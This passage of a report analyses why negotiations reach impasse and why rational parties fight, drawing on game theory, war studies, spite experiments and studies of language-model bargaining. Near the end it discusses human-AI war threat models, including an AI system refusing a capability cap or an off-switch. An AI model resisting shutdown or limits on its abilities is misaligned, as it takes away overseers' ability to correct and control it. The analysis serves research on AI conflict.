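2. If its partner departs from that standard, the agent checks whether the partner's moves fit another standard.
3. If they do, the agent chooses again from its own list instead of punishing.
4. If they don't, it treats the moves as defection and punishes as before.

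These agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. One norm-adaptive agent in a pair was enough to improve cooperation. The method assumes that each agent knows the other's payoffs, since otherwise an agent could not tell whether the other was following a different standard or defecting.

It also makes the agent easier to exploit. An agent that accepts two standards will end up following whichever one its partner insists on. In the concert game, suppose the row player prefers the utilitarian standard and the column player prefers the egalitarian one. If both accept either standard, they are equally likely to settle on each concert. Their average payoffs are then:

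| | Column accepts both | Column accepts only the egalitarian standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Row accepts only the utilitarian standard** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by being strict if the other is flexible, and by being flexible if the other is strict, as in a game of chicken. Norm-adaptive agents can settle an honest disagreement about fairness, but their designers still have a reason to shorten the list of standards their agents will accept and hope that the other side's designers don't do the same.

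### Fairness that favours the judge

People often sincerely believe in whichever standard suits them. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed experiments on this *self-serving bias* and concluded that it is an important cause of failed negotiations. Some studies of legal disputes randomly assigned people to the role of plaintiff or defendant before they read about a case. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have started with similar ideas about fairness, so any consistent difference between them afterwards must come from the role.

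Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to people giving more weight to information that supports their own side. Experimenters reduced the number of impasses by correcting the bias, which is good evidence that it was causing some of them. The review also covers a field study that found the same bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Swapping roles can help show whether a standard is self-serving. If Ann insists on Bach when it gives her 4 points and Ben 1, she may be a utilitarian or may just want 4 points. If she still insists on the larger total when she is the one who gets 1 point, she is giving up points for her standard, so it is probably sincere. If she argues for equality instead, her standard depends on her role. She may not have noticed this herself, so the swap doesn't show whether she was biased or was using fairness as an excuse.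 If she is asked what would be fair before she knows her role, neither bias nor tactics can shape her answer.

### Committing to a demand

A bargainer can also make a high demand on purpose and remove their own ability to lower it. *The Strategy of Conflict* gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he won't pay it. If the seller knows this and has no better offer, she should accept $16,000.

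The buyer's bet fails if the seller has made a similar bet that she won't take less than $18,000. Both would have accepted $17,000 before they bet, but now neither can. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), Vincent Crawford modelled bargainers who try to commit before knowing how hard it will be to back down. Rational bargainers may take this risk, and they reach an impasse when both find it too hard to back down. Ellingsen and Miettinen extended the model in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008) and showed that both sides may attempt aggressive commitments even when neither has private information.

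A simplified example shows why. Two bargainers would normally split 100 points equally, but each can first try to commit to a demand of 90. Each attempt works half the time. If only one works, that bargainer gets 90 and the other gets 10. If both work, nobody gets anything. The average payoffs are:

| | Don't try | Try |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't try** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Try** | 70, 30 | 37.5, 37.5 |

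Each bargainer does better by trying, whatever the other does, so both try. They reach an impasse in a quarter of cases and are worse off on average than if neither had tried. Their situation has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, although they are only dividing a sum of money.

This kind of impasse differs from the one in which Ann and Ben each claimed 60, because each of them expected the other to make a compatible claim. A bargainer who commits to 90 tries to make the other accept 10 by blocking any better option. This is deliberate conflict, even if the bargainer bears no ill will.

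### What an impasse can mean

When negotiators walk away with nothing, an observer should consider at least four explanations:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| No deal was possible | The parties' limits don't overlap |
| The parties had different standards | Each keeps to its own standard when they swap roles |
| One side gambled on the other yielding | It gives way on learning that the other can't |
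| One side refused in order to punish | It accepts the same terms when nobody chose them |

An observer can check whether a deal was possible by comparing the parties' *reservation prices*, which are the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will take. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, call these b and s. If b is at least s, any price from s to b is acceptable to both sides, and the two sides have b − s to share. If b is below s, walking away is the right result. An outsider rarely knows b and s in a real dispute, and bargainers may bluff about them, but an experimenter can set them.

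Even if the limits overlap, one side may not be trying to reach a deal. In *Negotiation Impasses*, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021) warn against assuming that the two sides have the same preferences just because a deal is possible. They also find that the tasks researchers use to study impasses tend to push negotiators towards agreement, so laboratory impasse rates may be too low.

The ultimatum game is useful for studying punishment because it rules out two of the other explanations for a failed deal. Any positive offer is better than nothing, so a profitable deal always exists. The offer is also final, so the responder can't be holding out for a better one. Yet people reject about 16% of offers on average, according to a review cited in *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026). Someone who rejects $20 out of $100 gives up $20 to make the proposer lose $80.

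The responder may want to punish a mean proposer, or may dislike unequal splits no matter who causes them. Sally Blount separated these motives in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995). She told some responders that the other player had chosen the offer, and others that it had been drawn at random. Responders were willing to accept less when the offer was random. The other player would receive the rest of the money either way, so a rejection did the same harm and prevented the same inequality. The difference comes from how people respond to being treated badly on purpose. By the definitions used here, a rejection for that reason is deliberate conflict, even if the proposer provoked it.

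In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003), Sanfey and colleagues found that people rejected unfair offers from human partners more often than unfair offers from a computer. Replacing the human partner with a computer removes both the person to punish and the person who would end up richer, so this comparison separates punishment from a dislike of inequality less well than Blount's does. In either design, people who reject a low offer that nobody chose may dislike inequality or may have misunderstood the game.

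### Impasses between language models

Researchers studying language models first need to check that an impasse occurred. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, negotiate in ordinary language, and used a program to detect agreements. The program counted 3 failures in 30 runs, but the full transcripts showed that two of these were agreements. In one, the agents had agreed on 60 units of one good and 40 of another without using the word "accept". In the other, they had used the word but put it on the wrong line. Correcting these errors raises the success rate from 90% to about 97%.

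When two models bargain over a price, they usually reach a deal if one is possible. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five older models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 10,000 of them, there was a price that suited both sides. Agents closed 86% to 98% of these deals, depending on the model and its role.

High opening demands were not the main cause of missed deals. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, far above the other models, but it then conceded faster than any other seller and closed 95.6% of possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded most slowly and had the lowest rate among sellers, 91.7%, as we would expect if some of its buyers gave up waiting. But Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer and had the lowest rate of any model in either role, 86.4%. Bergemann and colleagues link its missed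 deals to a tendency to walk away early. These are only correlations, since the researchers did not vary how fast any of these models conceded.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested causes more directly by having 13 models bargain against a program whose limits and rules the researchers knew. Twelve of the models closed at least 93% of the possible deals, and most closed over 97%. The other, GPT-4o-mini, is a much older model and closed only 52%. A simple program closed 99.9% by moving 30% of the way towards its own limit with each offer.

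The researchers then told the models what the other side was hiding, including its limit and how urgently it wanted a deal. Even with this information, 98% of the gap between GPT-4o-mini's payoff and the best achievable one remained, so its main problem was using the information rather than guessing it, which is a capability failure. The gap reflects bad prices as well as missed deals, so it doesn't show what caused the impasses specifically.

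A model that sometimes reaches an impasse may be doing better than one that always agrees, because a high agreement rate can include deals that an agent should have refused. In Liang and Xu (2026), *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine models reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a supplier, but the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases. The strongest models never did. When no profitable price existed, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time.

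The subject of the negotiation also matters. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and language models negotiate deals during a game of conquest. The models reached a deal in 94% of their negotiations, and people did so significantly less often. But only one player could win, so a person who left without a deal may have been right to refuse to help a rival.

Impasse was far more common when several agents negotiated over a set of rules. Andric had them bargain over issues such as limits on bank trading, and an authority would decide whatever remained unresolved after 15 turns. Without notes, 314 of 315 runs ended with no agreement. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning made the negotiations more varied in one case, but none of the 135 runs with reasoning on ended in agreement.

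The same models could agree if they kept a short private record of concessions and open issues. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went from no agreements in 45 runs to 43, and DeepSeek V3.2 went from none to 41. Taking notes should not have helped this much if the agents had been hostile or had irreconcilable standards. Andric also found that giving the agents the same notes ready-made had no effect, which suggests that the headings about concessions didn't help simply by reminding them to make some. Failure to keep track of the negotiation is therefore a better explanation. We can't say that the agents missed a profitable deal, though, because the issues had no numerical payoffs and there was no penalty for leaving them to the authority.

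Correlations can be especially misleading here. In *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), 74% of the negotiations in which agents often broke the required message format ended in impasse, compared with 44% of those in which they nearly always followed it. The two groups involved different models, so the gap could be due to some other difference between the models rather than to garbled messages.

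The clearest evidence about cause comes from Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*. Copies of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, represented three groups, each with instructions to get the most for its own group. One representative asked for a plan, another chose a single plan to put to the vote, and all three then voted. Unless the vote was unanimous, every group got a fallback payoff. One game had these payoffs:

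| Plan | Proposer | Party making the request | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requested** | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| **Put to the vote** | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| **Never put to the vote** | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| **Fallback** | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The party that had made the request voted no, and everyone got the fallback. It had asked for a plan that would have helped everyone, and it rejected one under which it would have lost 9 points, but someone who saw only the votes would blame it for blocking a deal. In all 60 games of the experiment, the party that stood to lose had asked for a plan that benefited all three groups. Across two versions of each game, the representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and this party voted against all 83 that would have hurt it.

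The proposer therefore caused the impasses, and its demands did not serve its own group either, which ended up with 41 points when it could have had 57. To test one possible reason, Ali ran each game with two copies of the proposer. Both saw the payoffs and a reminder that the offer needed three votes, but only one saw a count of how many groups each plan would benefit. With the count, agreements rose from 6 in 60 games to 31. The proposer could have worked out the count from the payoffs, so many of the original impasses came from its failure to do so or to use the result.

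Even with the count, the proposer made a losing offer in 29 of the 60 games. A proposer choosing at random would have done about as well, since half of the plans helped everyone. The actual proposer may have ignored the count or gambled that the other party would accept a loss. An earlier test with GPT-4.1 gave proposers a similar count and also told them to assume that representatives would vote against any loss. In 12 replayed games that required unanimity, compromise offers rose from one to nine. However, proposers received both pieces of information at once, so the test can't separate their effects. Telling proposers only how the others would vote would show how much of the problem came from gambling.

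## Costly fighting without hostile preferences

When two states can't agree on a border, one of them may attack. Both lose lives and money in a war, so they would do better to settle on terms that reflect their chances of winning. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why sensible leaders sometimes fail to do this, and the answers don't require either side to want the other to suffer.

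### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute some territory worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and fighting costs them c_A and c_B. On average, A gets p − c_A from a war and B gets 1 − p − c_B. Let x be A's share under a peaceful agreement. Both sides prefer the agreement to war when

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

Fearon calls the set of divisions that both sides find at least as good as war the *bargaining range*. Suppose A and B are fighting over a prize worth 1, each has an even chance of winning, and war costs each side 0.1. Each then expects 0.4 from fighting, so the range runs from a share of 0.4 for A to a share of 0.6. Its width is the sum of the two costs. Unequal strength shifts the range but doesn't narrow it. If A had an 80% chance of winning, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, and B would still prefer any share above 0.1 to war.

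The argument assumes that the parties can divide the territory however they like and that neither enjoys gambling with it. It also measures the costs of war relative to how much each state values the territory, so a state that cares little about it has high costs even if a war would do little damage.

By this reasoning, a good explanation of a war has to show what prevented an agreement, not just that a state expected to gain by fighting. A state that holds 0.2 of the territory and expects 0.4 from fighting would gain from a war, but it would gain more from an agreement that gave it 0.5. The two main explanations Fearon defends are private information that the parties have reason to misrepresent and promises that they would have reason to break.

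### When one side hides its costs

Suppose again that each side has an even chance of winning. A's cost of war is 0.1. A makes one final demand, and B either accepts it or fights. B's cost is either 0.3 or 0.05, with equal probability, and only B knows which. B will accept any demand up to 0.8 if its cost is high, but only up to 0.55 if its cost is low.

| A's demand | If B's cost is 0.3 | If B's cost is 0.05 | A's average payoff |
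|---|---|---|---|
| **0.55** | B accepts, A gets 0.55 | B accepts, A gets 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **0.8** | B accepts, A gets 0.8 | B fights, A gets 0.4 | 0.6 |

A does better on average by demanding 0.8, so half of these encounters end in war. In a war A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.45, and the 0.15 they could have shared is destroyed. A's demand was a good gamble that failed, not a miscalculation. A would make a safer demand if its own cost of war were above 0.2, or if it thought the chance of facing a high-cost opponent was below 37.5%.

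B can't prevent the war by telling A its cost, because a high-cost B also wants A to believe that its cost is low. It would then keep 0.45 instead of 0.2. Both kinds of B would say the same thing, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, costless announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random.

For example, on 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's Secretary of State had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning turned out to be true, but Russia would have had reason to give it even if it had been bluffing, so it had little effect on German leaders.

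A warning is more convincing if a bluffer would be unwilling to give it. Mobilising troops can work as a signal because it creates a real risk of war, which a state fears less if it expects to lose less by fighting. Because of that risk, mobilising may start a war even when the state is trying to prevent one.

States may also hide how strong they are. If A and B each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.6 from a war, and no division gives both that much. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

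Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that private information is a poor explanation for long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side knows a good deal about the other. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Britain's decision to fight in 1939 is also hard to explain this way. Britain made concessions while unsure what Hitler wanted, and went to war as it became more confident that it could not accept his aims. If hidden information is the only cause of a conflict, learning the truth should make fighting less likely, so when the parties become more willing to fight as they learn more about each other, the conflict must have another cause.

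### Promises that nobody can enforce

Now suppose A and B know everything about each other. A prize of 1 is at stake today and another tomorrow. A would win a war today with probability 0.8, but a war tomorrow with probability 0.2. Whoever wins a war today keeps both prizes, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

If A fights today, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole prize today, worth 1. Tomorrow B could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it won't leave A with more than 0.3. Peace is worth at most 1.3 to A, so A attacks.

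B expects only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from this war. Both sides would be better off if B gave A all of today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's, since A would get 1.6 and B 0.4. But once B is the stronger side, it has no reason to hand over 0.6 to an opponent that could get only 0.1 by fighting. A can predict this, so it can't rely on the deal even if it understands B perfectly. Fearon points out that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an attack.

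Under Powell's general condition, a shift in power leads to war if the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows by more than the two sides would lose by fighting now. In the example, B can secure 0.3 today and 0.7 tomorrow, a rise of 0.4, while a war today would lose the two sides only 0.2 of the 2 available. If A's chance of winning fell to 0.5 instead of 0.2, the amount B could secure would rise by only 0.1, and the two sides could keep the peace without a binding promise.

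A rising state can therefore reduce the risk of being attacked by limiting its growth or sharing its gains. Under an old diplomatic practice, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. Fearon interprets this practice as a way to reduce that risk.

Concessions can shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted tiny Finnish islands to help defend Leningrad, and Finland refused, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. An observer who considered only the value of the islands could mistake the refusal for stubbornness.

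A *first-strike advantage* creates the same problem without any wait until tomorrow. Let p_F be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and p_S its chance if B does. Neither side gains from a surprise attack only if

p_F − c_A ≤ x ≤ p_S + c_B.

Suppose fighting costs each side 0.1, and striking first raises A's chance of winning from 0.35 to 0.65. Each side would then need a share of at least 0.55 to stay peaceful, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

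The gunslingers differ from Schelling's householder and burglar, who may shoot only because each fears that the other is about to. Convincing the householder that the burglar won't shoot would prevent the shooting, but convincing a gunslinger that his opponent won't shoot would only make attacking look safer. Fearon doubts that the gunslingers' extreme case is common, because the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. A first-strike advantage more often makes other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of agreements that would hold.

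Some stakes, such as a throne or a holy site, are hard to divide. If one side must get everything and the other nothing, the loser would rather fight for an expected 0.4. Fearon treats indivisibility as a third possible cause, but a less convincing one, because states can usually pay each other or trade concessions on other issues. Powell shows that indivisibility is a commitment problem. If A and B toss a coin for the holy site, each expects 0.5, more than the 0.4 they expect from war. But the loser of the toss has nothing and can still expect 0.4 from fighting, so they need a way to enforce the result.

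### Testing the causes in experiments

An experimenter can reveal hidden information or make a promise enforceable and see whether the fighting stops. If A's gamble caused the war in the first example, showing A the true cost of war for B should prevent it. Showing A the same figure in the second example would change nothing, because A already knows it. An enforceable promise about tomorrow's prize should prevent the war in the second example but not in the first.

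Changing how long the parties will deal with each other also helps. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a longer future can support cooperation because players have more to lose from punishment. When power is shifting, a longer future can instead make attacking more attractive. Suppose the earlier example has a third day with another prize of 1, and A's chance of winning stays at 0.2 after the first day. Fighting at once is now worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.3 to A, while peace is worth at most 1.5. The extra day raises A's gain from attacking from 0.2 to 0.8.

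Tingley (2011) tested this prediction in *The Dark Side of the Future*. People bargained over a resource for real money while their bargaining strength changed. They reached wasteful outcomes more often when the interaction was more likely to continue. Neither a general dislike of the other person nor confusion about the rules would obviously produce this pattern.

Bergemann and colleagues' language-model buyers and sellers each knew only their own limit, so some of the deals they missed could have been lost to reasonable gambles like A's. But Zhang and colleagues' test showed that hidden information explains little of GPT-4o-mini's poor bargaining.

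The button experiment by Simunovic and colleagues does not test for a first-strike advantage in Fearon's sense, because attackers gained nothing except protection. To create the gunslingers' problem, the experimenters would have to let attackers keep some of the money they took.

### Objections to the bargaining account

Leaders may enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens pay for it. Fearon considers this very important in practice but leaves it out of the model, which treats each state as a single actor. Adding it to the model changes the range of divisions both sides would accept. If A's leader bears none of the cost, the range shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to 0.5–0.6, but a deal is still possible. If the leader also gains more than 0.1 from the war itself, perhaps by staying in office, no division satisfies both sides.

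Similarly, a party that feels its honour is at stake may prefer to fight even when it expects to lose, and if it would be ashamed enough to give in, there may be no bargaining range. That party need not care whether its opponent suffers. Fighting for honour can resemble fighting for a reputation. Fearon suggests that a small nation may fight a losing war to show others that it is hard to subjugate. If nobody else will find out, a party that cares only about its reputation should give way, but one that cares about honour may still fight.

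Another objection is that leaders go to war because they misjudge their chances. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that wars usually begin when nations disagree about their relative strength, and he attributed much of this disagreement to irrational moods. Fearon replies that fully rational leaders would disagree only if they had different information, but he accepts that real leaders may more often disagree because they draw different conclusions from the same facts. A rational leader should treat a rival's refusal to back down as a sign that the rival may be stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chances for this reason. When poor reasoning causes the disagreement, sharing secret information may not resolve it.

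Critics can also say that the theory fits any war after the fact. States always have secrets, and no world government enforces their promises, so these conditions alone can't explain why only some disputes lead to war. Fearon agrees, but replies that the models identify what has to vary, such as the size of a power shift compared with the cost of fighting. Powell similarly worries that "commitment problem" could become a catch-all label, and offers the condition about shifting power partly to prevent this.

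The condition would be less credible if power shifted quickly, war threatened only small losses, and the parties still kept the peace without enforceable promises. Researchers have to estimate the shift and the losses without using the outcome as evidence, because after a war it is easy to find a secret or a distrusted promise that seems to explain it.

### Whether this is deliberate conflict

A's attack in the two-day example is deliberate conflict because A chooses to fight, but A seeks to defeat B only to secure the prizes. If someone guaranteed A a payoff of 1.5 without a war, A would have no reason to attack. If A also valued B's defeat for its own sake, it might attack anyway.

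Responsibility is less clear when one side hides its costs of fighting. If B's costs are low, it chooses to fight because war gives it 0.45 and A's demand would leave it with 0.2. A would have preferred B to accept, but knew the demand might lead to war. An observer who blames whoever attacked first would blame B and overlook the risk A took in making the demand.

### Would AI agents avoid these fights?

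Clifton applies Fearon's account to very capable AI systems. These systems might have options that states lack, such as letting an opponent inspect their code or a copy of themselves. They might also be able to build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty.

Inspection would prevent the war in the first example. A would demand 0.8 from a high-cost B and 0.55 from a low-cost one, and B would accept in both cases. But only A would benefit. Its average payoff would rise from 0.6 to 0.675, while B would get 0.2 or 0.45, as before, and so has no reason to agree to the inspection. If A would otherwise have made the safe demand, a high-cost B would lose 0.25 by agreeing.

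An agent may reveal private information only if the other side first limits how it will use that information. Clifton suggests that agents could make copies that inspect each other and report back only what the agents need for a bargain. For example, an agent could reveal its military strength and a secret technology on condition that the other agent commits not to exploit the technology. The two could then settle their dispute by a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning a war. If agents can disclose and commit conditionally in this way, an efficient peaceful equilibrium always exists, though they may still fail to reach it.

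| Cause of fighting | What would remove it | Why it may fail between AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden costs or strength | Inspection, with limits on how each side uses the results | An agent's willingness to fight may be too complex to verify |
| Shifting power | A binding promise about future shares, or slower growth | Agents may be able to fight before they can bind themselves |
| First-strike advantage | A binding promise not to attack, or better defences | An agent may fall behind while it builds a more trustworthy successor |
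| Indivisible stakes | A lottery with an enforced result | The loser may be able to ignore the result |

Timing matters for most of these remedies. Clifton warns that early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other well or design trustworthy successors. Small improvements could even do harm, because an agent that becomes better at making its threats credible may make more of them, and it will have to carry out those that fail.

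Agents can make incompatible demands even with full transparency and perfectly binding commitments. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni assumes that agents have no private information and make only credible commitments. They can still fight if one commits to taking at least 50% of a resource and the other commits to taking 70%. The agents don't have to commit at the same time, and their commitments can depend on each other. For instance, an agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and otherwise insist on at least half.

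An agent that expects its opponent to make a tough commitment to pressure it into giving way might refuse to learn about the opponent's commitments until it has made its own. If both agents do this, neither can adjust to the other, and they may commit to demands that add up to more than there is to divide. So if two agents fight even though they can inspect each other and make binding promises, incompatible commitments are a more likely cause than either of Fearon's two explanations. Clifton suggests a rule that sends the agents to another round of bargaining whenever their first commitments clash.

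Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers conflict between humans and AI systems that have different goals and about as much power as humans. Each side would find it hard to judge its chances because no such war has happened and AI benchmark scores don't translate into a probability of victory. Goldstein accepts that two equally unsure sides could still agree about the odds, but humans and AI systems may also interpret the same evidence differently. Inspection would not necessarily settle the resulting disagreement, which comes from how the two sides reason.

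The case for shifting power as a cause of conflict is stronger. AI capabilities tend to rise with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and AI systems can help improve their successors. Humans would then be in A's position in the two-day example, with a better chance of winning today than tomorrow. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities, which would make the shift smaller. But an agreement to cap an AI system's abilities or give humans an off-switch would itself shift power towards humans. The AI system would need assurance about how humans would treat it afterwards, and might refuse the agreement for much the same reason that Finland refused to give up its islands.

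Goldstein also worries that humans and AI systems might fail to limit a war once it began. Human enemies can agree to spare cities or stop at a coastline, but an AI system may have no cities or territory for humans to spare in return. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but illustrates it with a stag hunt in which each side would limit the war if it were sure the other would too. In this report's terms, a war that escalated for this reason would have become total through miscoordination, even if one side had started it deliberately.

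## Deliberate harm and how experiments isolate it

The states in Fearon's models fight without wanting each other to suffer, but some people do want others to lose, and researchers have measured how much they will pay to make that happen. People can choose someone else's loss for several reasons, however. In a 1972 thesis, Hartman counted at least five motives for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma alone, including a wish to lower the other player's payoff and a wish to come out ahead.

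### Four motives for harm

Let x be a player's own payoff and y the other player's. The positive numbers s, r and k measure how strong each motive is.

| Motive | What the player maximises | Why the player harms |
|---|---|---|
| Spite | x − sy | The other's loss is worth having in itself |
| Relative advantage | x + r(x − y) | The harm widens a lead or narrows a deficit |
| Punishment | x − kwy, where w is 1 if the other has done wrong and 0 if not | The other deserves it |
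| Harm as a tool | x + g, where g is what the harm brings later | The harm pays |

Suppose Ann and Ben have 4 points each, and Ann can pay 1 point to destroy 3 of Ben's. If s = 1.5, r = 1 and k = 1, the four motives predict these choices:

| Ann's motive | Pay 1 to destroy 3 | Pay 3 to destroy 3 | Pay 1 to destroy 3 after Ben cheats her | Pay 1 to destroy 3 and earn 5 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
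| Spite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relative advantage | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Punishment | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harm as a tool | No | No | No | Yes |

If harming Ben also earns Ann 5 points, she has a reason to harm him whatever she feels towards him, so her choice doesn't show whether she is hostile. Experimenters who want to isolate hostility therefore make sure that harm brings no material gain and no protection, unlike the pre-emptive strikes that Simunovic and colleagues studied. If each player also earns most by doing no harm, whatever the other does, neither has to guess the other's choice. Under these conditions, greed, fear and mismatched expectations are no longer good explanations for harm.

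Spite and relative advantage are harder to separate. Dividing x + r(x − y) by 1 + r gives x − sy, where s = r/(1 + r), and doesn't change which option is best. A player who wants to be ahead therefore chooses exactly like a spiteful player with that value of s. This s is always below 1, so such a player never gives up 3 points to destroy 3, as a player with s above 1 would. If every option to destroy points removes more from the other player than it takes from the destroyer, researchers can't distinguish mild spite from competitiveness.

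### Giving up points to stay ahead

Minas and colleagues ran a game with the same structure as Ann's first choice in 1960, except that both players could do the harm. *Game H4* had these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting always lowers the defector's score by 1 point and the other player's by 3. Yet at least one player defected in 72% of plays, according to *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026), an essay that revisits the experiment. Minas and colleagues concluded that players were partly trying to maximise the difference between their scores.

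The 72% is weaker evidence than it looks, because two players choosing by coin toss would produce at least one defection in 75% of plays, and early laboratories did not routinely check that people understood the rules. Minas and colleagues saw competitive choices in several of their games, which makes pure confusion less likely, but the H4 figure alone can't rule it out.

A milder motive could also make fear a reason to defect again. Suppose players don't want a lead but hate being behind, so they maximise x − a·max(0, y − x), where a measures how much they hate it. In H4, such a player defects only if 2a times the chance that the other will defect exceeds 1. With a = 1, the player defects when that chance is above one half. This player fears falling behind, although defecting never protects any money.

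In the 1960s McClintock and colleagues studied a similar game, the *Maximizing Difference game*. *The effects of reward structure and partner's cooperation upon strategy* (Solomon and Kaufmann, 1972) used a version with a larger reward for cooperation. Both players earn 10 points if both cooperate and nothing if both compete. If only one competes, that player earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Competing against a cooperator therefore means giving up 5 points to gain a lead of 5, which is worthwhile only if r is above 1. Competing against a competitor sacrifices no points and avoids falling behind, so even a slight wish to keep up is enough reason to do it.

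Solomon and Kaufmann dealt with this by inventing the partners, who either always cooperated or always competed. They ran five rounds with 200 ninth-graders at two schools near Toronto, and varied whether each side was playing for points or for money. With a cooperative partner, pupils cooperated in these shares of the last four rounds:

| Pupil plays for | Partner plays for | First school | Second school |
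|---|---|---|---|
| Points | Points | 54% | 48% |
| Points | Money | 66% | 52% |
| Money | Points | 80% | 82% |
| Money | Money | 64% | 84% |

Pupils competed most when nothing real was at stake for anyone. McClintock and McNeel had found in 1966 that larger money rewards increased cooperation. Much of the competition may therefore have been a way to make a dull task more interesting. If pupils were acting out of spite, they should also have competed more when a partner stood to lose real money, but those at the first school who were playing for points competed significantly less. The second school showed no clear difference. Each figure comes from only 11 to 14 pupils, so the percentages are rough.

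### Burning other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, let people pay to destroy, or "burn", each other's earnings. Groups of four started with nearly equal sums and played a computerised gambling game, during which two players openly received extra cash (Reason, 2002). According to Innovations Report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*, 62% of people burned some of the others' money, and about half of all the earnings were destroyed. When the price of burning rose, people usually cut back by a smaller percentage than the price had risen, so they spent more on it in total.

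Burners may have been punishing undeserved luck or reducing inequality rather than acting out of spite. They took more from richer players, and Zizzo and Oswald found that many of them, especially the disadvantaged ones, cared about whether a person deserved the money. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) deliberately uses the same kind of game to study judgements about what people deserve. Participants could spend 20 of their own tokens to wipe out the 100-token bonus of somebody who had looked up answers from a language model.

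People may also burn others' money because they expect others to burn theirs and want to get even. Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* weakened this motive by carrying out only one randomly chosen person's decision. If Ann's decision counts, nobody has burned her money, so she has no loss to avenge. Almost half of the participants still burned money, and they removed about 23% of the others' earnings. But about three in four seemed to want a more equal ranking, so inequality remained a likely reason for burning.

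### Hiding who did it

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, designed the *joy-of-destruction game* to remove inequality as well. Forty students in the Netherlands worked in fixed, anonymous pairs. In each round, each student earned money by filling in one to three questionnaires about magazine advertisements, with the number chosen at random. Each could then destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's earnings, at no cost and for no gain.

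In the open version, students could see what their partner had done, and they destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. In the hidden version, a random draw also destroyed between nothing and €1.60, and students saw only the total loss. They chose to destroy money in 39.4% of decisions. The random draw could not always hide this, since a total above €1.60 proved that the partner had done some of the damage. By a simple calculation, a student who destroyed the full 80 cents would be exposed in 8 of 17 cases, while one who destroyed 10 cents would be exposed in only 1 of 17.

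Boredom, confusion and a wish to please the experimenter should have affected both versions, so they are poor explanations for the difference. Inequality doesn't explain it either. Students who had filled in one questionnaire, and so had probably earned less than their partner, destroyed 14 cents on average in the hidden version. Those who had filled in two destroyed 22 cents, although they could expect their partner to have earned the same.

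Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the restraint in the open version to fear of retaliation rather than kindness. In both versions, destruction jumped in the last round, when nobody could retaliate any more, which supports their explanation. But conscience may matter too, because people seem to find it easier to do harm that might have happened without them. In *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), players with equal sums decided once whether to pay to reduce the other's payoff. They did so significantly more often when chance might have destroyed the money anyway. A purely spiteful player should have done so less often, because the same payment then bought less expected harm.

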